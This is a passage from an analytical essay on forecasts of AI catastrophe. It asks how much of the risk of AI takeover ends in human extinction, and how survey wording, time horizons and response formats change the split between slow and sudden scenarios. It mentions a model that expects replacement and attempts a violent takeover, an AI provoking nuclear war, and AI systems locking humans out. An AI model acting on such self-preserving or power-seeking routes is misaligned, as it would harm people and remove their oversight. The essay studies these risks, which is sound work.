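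Levin also pointed out that societies often limit the damage from a threat until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. He compared the likely distribution of deaths to that of airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. He added that AI systems might not be as rational as Greenblatt's calculation assumes, since today's models often misbehave by slipping into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

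His figures cover every future with superintelligence, whether or not it takes over:

- Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive in zoo-like conditions: 29%.
- Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people: 8%.
- Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people: 63%.

If AI took over, Levin expected about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expected 50%. Levin didn't explain how he derived the 89% from the list, but the numbers fit if every takeover falls into the first two categories and those in the second kill half of humanity on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%. Extinction would then make up at most 78% of takeovers (29/37), since the 29% includes some outcomes with survivors. Counting only extinction would therefore exclude at least 22% of the takeover risk.

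That calculation gives no probability to a takeover in which almost nobody dies, although Levin argues that a very low death toll is one of the two likely results. If 10 of his 63 points were such takeovers, the expected share of deaths would fall to 70% (33/47) and the excluded share would rise to at least 38% (1 − 29/47). His reasoning is better evidence that death tolls would be either very low or very high than that most would be very high.

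The clustering is uncertain too. A reader of Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI could take over by tricking countries into a nuclear war, if it had enough robots left to rebuild. Greenblatt thought a large exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and saw no strong case that nuclear winter would kill far more. If he is right, at least one plausible route to takeover would have a death toll between Levin's two extremes.

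Greenblatt based his low figure for deaths in the takeover partly on human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's population. Several commenters replied that coup leaders want people to rule and that mass murder would bring sanctions, while an AI might need neither subjects nor trading partners. This objection weakens the comparison a good deal. Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI that gains power gradually may have nothing to gain from killing people at any point, because violence would only provoke a stronger response. However, *Quick polls on AGI doom* raises the possibility that a model that expects its developer to replace it within about a year would attempt a takeover with poor odds rather than wait, and would then probably need violence or the threat of it.

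### Removing the survivors from two estimates

Shlegeris, who gave about 35% for an AI takeover within ten years, said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying his 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction, possibly as late as three centuries afterwards. Counting only extinction therefore excludes three quarters of his takeover risk. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both work at Redwood Research, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of the 25%.

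Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached a much lower estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six steps happening by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
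| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **About 5%** |

The first five steps give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and the last step lowers it to 5.1%. The last step is a value judgement because Carlsmith follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is based on lost potential. He gives this step 95% rather than 100% because the AI systems might create something good, for example if intelligent beings tend to converge on similar aims or if the systems turn out to be happy. He doubts one proposed reason for convergence, that some aims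 are objectively right. He thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but wants people to choose it deliberately.

Someone who counts only extinction has to replace the 95% with the probability that disempowerment kills everyone. Using Greenblatt's 25% lowers the product to about 1.4% and excludes 74% of the original risk (1 − 0.25/0.95). The excluded share doesn't depend on the first five steps. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. If the increase came entirely from those steps, the chance of extinction would rise to more than 2.6%, and the excluded share would still be 74%.

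This substitution is only an illustration, because Carlsmith and Greenblatt were describing slightly different events. Carlsmith includes AI systems that gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, while Greenblatt excludes power gained through deals that the AI systems mostly honour. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that one system takes over or that capabilities rise very quickly, so his 5% could include some slow takeovers. Peaceful routes to power would presumably kill fewer people at first, though Critch and Duvenaud both describe how a slow loss of control could end in death.

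The next table applies different assumptions about survival to both estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no figure, so the last row uses 95% to represent their view.

| Extinction given a takeover | Shlegeris: chance of extinction | Shlegeris: excluded share | Carlsmith: chance of extinction | Carlsmith: excluded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Greenblatt) | 9% | 75% | 1.4% | 74% |
| 78% (the most that Levin's figures allow) | 27% | 22% | 4.2% | 17% |
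| 95% (illustrative) | 33% | 5% | 5.1% | 0% |

Shlegeris's estimate of takeover is about six times Carlsmith's estimate of disempowerment, but their excluded shares are almost the same in every row. The value at the bottom right is zero because Carlsmith's chance that disempowerment is a catastrophe happens to equal the chance of extinction in that row, not because every disempowerment ends in extinction.

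### What past cases suggest

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and measured how often they led to extinction or to a transfer of resources. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 was between about 0.03% and 4%. The average degree of AI control over the resources people now hold was much higher, at 16% to 26%. He concluded that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two.

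Freitas-Groff's comparisons vary widely. One is with the arrival of humans, after which about half of all large animal species died out. Other clever species have not had this effect, so he also divided that half by the eight living great ape species, which gives 6%, and by about 450 primate species, which gives 0.1%. He compared AI with asteroids and other known extinction threats, with dangerous past inventions, and with the rate of serious defects in cars and medicines. For control, he used the share of resources held by governments and companies, the share of work that machines could automate, and how often major inventions transform society.

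Freitas-Groff's control figure is mostly an expected share of resources, so dividing the average extinction figure by it doesn't reliably give the excluded share. The upper extinction figure and the lower control figure would give 75% (1 − 4/16), the same as Greenblatt's. But a control figure of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AI controls everything, or near-certainty that it controls a fifth and people keep the rest. Freitas-Groff also notes that AI control could increase humanity's potential, in which case it would not be a catastrophe.

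The gap between the control and extinction averages also arises because they draw on different comparisons. In the species comparison, to which Freitas-Groff gave the most weight, extinction is slightly more common than control, with fifty-year averages of 6.7% and 6.0%. The overall average for control is higher because the other comparisons that measure it are with governments, automation and inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, while the extinction average includes asteroids and exploding stars, which are rare and have no goals. These numbers give little reason to expect people to survive if AI resembles a new species, and more if it resembles a corporation.

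A commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* objected that nothing in the past threatened all carbon-based life. A superintelligence might remove the oxygen from the air to stop its machines from corroding, which no animal or government could do. Freitas-Groff was inclined to think the species figures were too low, though he noted that humans have some control over how they design AI, which other animals never had over humans. He meant the base rates as a starting point for adjustment, and they show that the probability of losing control can be worrying even without any assumptions about an AI's motives. Greenblatt, Levin and Soares disagree mainly about those motives, so the base rates can't settle whether an AI would keep people alive after a takeover.

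## How the form of the question changes the split

Greenblatt, Levin and Soares disagree about what AI systems would do, but forecasters who agree about that can still divide the risk differently if they are asked different questions. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups different lists of slow and sudden AI scenarios, but psychologists have run similar experiments on other subjects. Simple probability explains some further differences.

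### The number of options

People who divide probability among listed options tend to spread it more evenly than their knowledge justifies. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

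In one of the five studies, MBA students gave probabilities for which business school would come first in the next Business Week ranking. One group divided the probability among Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton and "none of the above". The other group had only two options, Wharton and any other school, with the same four rivals named in the second. The median probability for Wharton was 30% in the first group and 60% in the second.

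An even split would have given Wharton 16.7% with six options and 50% with two. Both medians were 10 to 13 points above those figures, as if the students had started from an even split and added a little for Wharton's reputation. Both groups read the same names, so the second group can't have given Wharton a higher probability simply because it forgot about Harvard. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

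The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any list. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several experiments from 2003, this time with 603 Americans. Some participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. Others estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. The median was 24% for the first wording and 15% for the second, although the event was the same. When participants judged a job candidate after reading part of a recommendation letter, the two kinds of wording gave medians of 70% and 50%.

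Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. Ding and Feldman found no clear difference for a question about a company in the Dow Jones index, or when people chose between a safe payment and a riskier, larger one. Still, forecasters may well give slow loss of control a higher probability when asked "Will people lose control slowly?" than when asked which of six catastrophes will happen.

### Naming the parts

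People also tend to assign more probability to a category when the question lists its parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked undergraduates what share of deaths result from natural causes, and the mean answer was 56%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the mean answers were 18%, 20% and 29%, which add up to 67%.

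Their theory explains this with "support", the strength of the evidence a person sees for an event as someone has described it:

probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

When an event is split into parts that are described separately, the parts together get at least as much support as the event described as a whole. Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "slow erosion" and 3 for "sudden takeover", so slow erosion gets 40% of the risk (2 ÷ 5). If a surveyor instead splits slow erosion into loss of influence over the economy, over culture and over the state, and each part gets a support of 1, the slow share rises to 50% (3 ÷ 6). If the surveyor splits only the sudden side, into two takeover stories with a support of 2 each, the slow share falls to 33% (2 ÷ 6).

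Expertise doesn't remove this effect either. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found in 1995 that doctors gave possible diagnoses a higher total probability when the diagnoses were listed separately. But unusual examples can lower an estimate. In a 2004 experiment by Steven Sloman and colleagues, people put the probability of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" at 40%, and death from any disease at 55%. A survey whose only example of slow erosion is an odd one, such as a tax that drives the last humans off their land, might therefore get a lower estimate than a survey that gives no examples.

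Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers gave a higher mean estimate when the question named a loss of control than when it covered every cause, which is a more extreme effect than ordinary unpacking. That comparison concerned the total risk, but describing particular scenarios could affect the split in the same way.

### An even split in the 2020 survey

The 2020 scenario survey had six options, so an even split would have given each 16.7%. The reported means were 15% to 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for "other". At first sight, this looks like partition dependence.

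The individual answers fit that explanation much less well, because most respondents divided the probability unevenly and favoured different scenarios. A weaker pull towards an even split is still possible. Suppose it moved each answer some fraction of the way from the respondent's real belief to 16.7%. At least a quarter of respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario 5% or less. For them, the fraction could be at most 30%, because a larger one would have put their answers above 5% even if they considered the scenario impossible (0.3 × 16.7 = 5). It may have been larger for other respondents, but 30% seems a reasonable figure to try.

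With that pull, the 18% for slow erosion would reflect an average belief of 18.6%. The correction is small because 18% is already close to an even split across the list. A different list could have changed the result more, as the next table shows for the same belief and pull.

| List of options | Slow erosion's share of an even split | Mean answer for slow erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Eight options, one of them slow | 12.5% | 17% |
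| Six options, one of them slow (the 2020 list) | 16.7% | 18% |
| Eight options, three of them slow | 37.5% | 24% |
| Two options, "slow erosion" and "anything else" | 50% | 28% |

If AI researchers adjusted as little as the MBA students did, the last figure would be about 48%. That seems too high given how unevenly most of the researchers answered, but even with the smaller range in the table, a difference of a few points between slow and sudden scenarios means little.

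People can assign too little probability to the option "other." When experimenters remove some branches from a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, people don't move enough of the probability to the remaining catch-all branch. An economy that stops needing people was not among the named scenarios in 2020, so it probably received less probability as part of "other" than it would have as a separate option.

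The pull towards an even split can also be close to zero. In the 2023 survey of sceptics and concerned participants, people divided probability among about eleven outcomes. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of AI extinction were 0.01% to 0.03%. Moving 1% of the way towards an even split would have raised each median to about 0.1%.

### Which catastrophe comes first

A sudden AI catastrophe can prevent a slow one, so the two are what statisticians call competing risks. Similarly, a disease that kills many people young leaves fewer to die of cancer in old age, so cancer deaths can be rare even if cancer is very dangerous to anyone who lives long enough. If an AI takeover comes first, people have no influence left to lose gradually, so that future adds nothing to the slow share, however likely erosion would have been without the takeover.

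The relation is:

reported slow risk = (1 − sudden risk) × slow risk in worlds that avoid a sudden catastrophe

Critch gives 35% to an early loss of control and 50% to slow extinction. His estimates imply a 77% chance of slow extinction in the 65% of worlds that avoid the early loss of control (50 ÷ 65). The 50% figure is lower because it also counts worlds that never reach the slow path.

Two people can agree with Critch about that 77% and still report very different slow shares:

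| Sudden risk | Reported slow risk | Total | Slow share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 78% | 94% |
| 35% (Critch) | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| 70% | 23% | 93% | 25% |
| 90% | 8% | 98% | 8% |

Forecasters who assign slow erosion a small share of the probability of AI catastrophe may think slow erosion is unlikely, or may only expect something else to happen first. Mowshowitz is in the second group, since he thinks gradual disempowerment would still be a major problem if humanity survived the earlier threats.

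Competing risks also affect how much prevention would achieve. If people removed Critch's entire 35% risk, slow extinction would become 77% likely, so the total would fall only from 85% to 77%. Removing the slow risk instead would lower the total to 35%. Both calculations assume that preventing one catastrophe leaves the danger of the other unchanged. Critch's remedies for the two risks are partly separate, since he thinks obedient AI would do little against industrial dehumanization. A strong global authority might reduce both risks, or it might prevent an AI takeover and then become a permanent dictatorship itself.

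The correction is small for people with low totals. Someone who has a total of 10% and divides it like the average respondent in 2020 gives slow erosion 1.8 points. If all the other catastrophes came first, the risk of slow erosion in the remaining worlds would be 2.0% (1.8 ÷ 91.8). The correction is larger for Christiano, whose 15 points for other irreversible damage become 22% in worlds with neither an AI takeover nor mass death (15 ÷ 69), though some of that damage could be sudden.

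In principle, slow erosion can also come first and hide part of the sudden risk. But a week-long seizure of power could interrupt a fifty-year decline at many points.

### Slow declines that end in a takeover

The competing-risks calculation treats every catastrophe as either slow or sudden, but the future Duvenaud considers most likely is both, with people gradually losing influence before something suddenly seizes what they have left.

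Suppose that by 2060 AI systems run most ministries, banks and armies, and that a group of them locks people out of everything else in one weekend. One forecaster may call this sudden because the lockout took a weekend, while another may call it slow because it followed decades of delegation to AI. A third might look for the date when recovery became impossible, which could be that weekend or years earlier.

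The choice of whether to count mixed futures as slow or sudden can easily matter more than partition dependence. In the illustrative split of Duvenaud's estimate, mixed futures held 40 of the 75 points, and counting them as slow rather than sudden raised the slow share from 27% to 80%. The difference always equals the mixed futures' share of the total, here 53% (40 ÷ 75). If respondents may count a future under both headings, slow catastrophes get 80% and sudden ones 73%, which adds up to 153%.

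The 2020 survey didn't allow a takeover to count under Part 1, so every future with a takeover fell on the sudden side. This at least made different people's answers easier to compare. Critch, by contrast, counts a path as slow even if it ends in armed conflict. If a third of the 50 percentage points he gives the slow path ended in a sudden war, and someone moved them to the sudden side, his slow share would fall from 59% to 39% while his total stayed the same.

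Mixed futures also complicate the argument about prevention. In the weekend takeover, the earlier decline in human influence made the sudden catastrophe possible, so stopping that decline would also have lowered the risk of a sudden catastrophe. Researchers could estimate how likely respondents think such futures are by asking two questions about each catastrophe: whether people had already lost most of their influence gradually, and whether one or more AI systems then seized power.

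### Ten years, 75 years and a thousand

Ten years suits a question about the next few generations of AI systems, and 75 years reaches roughly to 2100. Participants in the 2023 collaboration also looked a thousand years ahead. To isolate the effect of the period, suppose that each year carries a constant 1% chance of a sudden catastrophe and a constant 0.2% chance that a slow one becomes complete. For a yearly risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

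A surveyor might ask about each catastrophe as if the other could not happen, or might ask which will come first. The answers would be:

| Period | Sudden, considered alone | Slow, considered alone | Sudden comes first | Slow comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 75 years | 53% | 14% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | Over 99.9% | 86% | 83% | 17% |

When each catastrophe is considered separately, the sudden one is almost five times as likely as the slow one over ten years, but only about 1.2 times as likely over a thousand. The ratio shrinks even though the yearly risks stay the same, because the probability of the sudden catastrophe gets so close to 100% that it has little room to grow, while the probability of the slow one keeps rising. When the question is which comes first, slow erosion accounts for one sixth of the total probability over any period,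 because its yearly risk is one sixth of the combined 1.2%.

A decline that takes forty years can't finish in the first ten, so the risk from slow erosion wouldn't be constant from the start. If the 0.2% yearly risk began only after 40 years, slow erosion's share of all catastrophes would be zero after 10 years, about 7% after 75 and 11% after 1,000. A forecast over a short period therefore leaves out much more of the risk from slow erosion than of the risk from a takeover.

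The participants in the 2023 collaboration did not expect a constant risk either. The sceptics gave the six harmful outcomes a 7.6% chance by 2100, or about 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance by 3023 would be 64%, but they gave 30%. The concerned group gave 35% by 2100, or almost 0.6% a year. At that rate, the outcomes would be nearly certain within a thousand years, but the group gave 40%. Both groups apparently thought the yearly risk from AI would fall if humanity got through the first century, so readers can't extend a forecast for 2100 by assuming that the risk stays the same.

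The period a question covers can change which group looks more worried. In the 2022 tournament and its public survey, experts put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the public put it at 5%. But the median year in which the public expected extinction was 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts.

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect came from changing how people wrote their answers. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

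The Institute then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than before.

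The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The examples clearly affected some people's answers. When the Institute removed the least likely examples from a later survey, several participants simply chose the lowest number left on the list, Karger says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). They may not have known how small that number was, or they may have wanted to say that extinction was extremely unlikely. Percentages can also be misleadingly high. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

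At the time of the interview, the Institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees expected a weaker effect, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the effect were much weaker and estimates fell only a thousandfold, superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction would become about 1 in 260,000.

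The split was far more stable than the totals. AI accounted for 40% of the extinction risk in percentages (2 ÷ 5) and 50% in odds (15 million ÷ 30 million). These shares are approximate because they come from medians, but they suggest that a format can distort two estimates by a similar factor and leave their ratio nearly unchanged. The excluded share might also change little if people give the broad and narrow estimates in the same format. If someone gave 5% for all catastrophic outcomes and then 1 in 30 million for extinction, the excluded share would be over 99.999%, and most of that could be an effect of the format.

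Using percentages throughout may still make extinction look like a larger part of the risk than some people believe it is, particularly in groups with low totals. People who consider extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because they rarely use smaller percentages. With a broad estimate of 5%, an answer of 1% gives an excluded share of 80%, but if they meant 1 in 100,000, the share would be 99.98%.

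Researchers can't check forecasts of human extinction against past cases, but they can test question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. A few hundred people had answered by then, and some formats were producing more accurate estimates than others.
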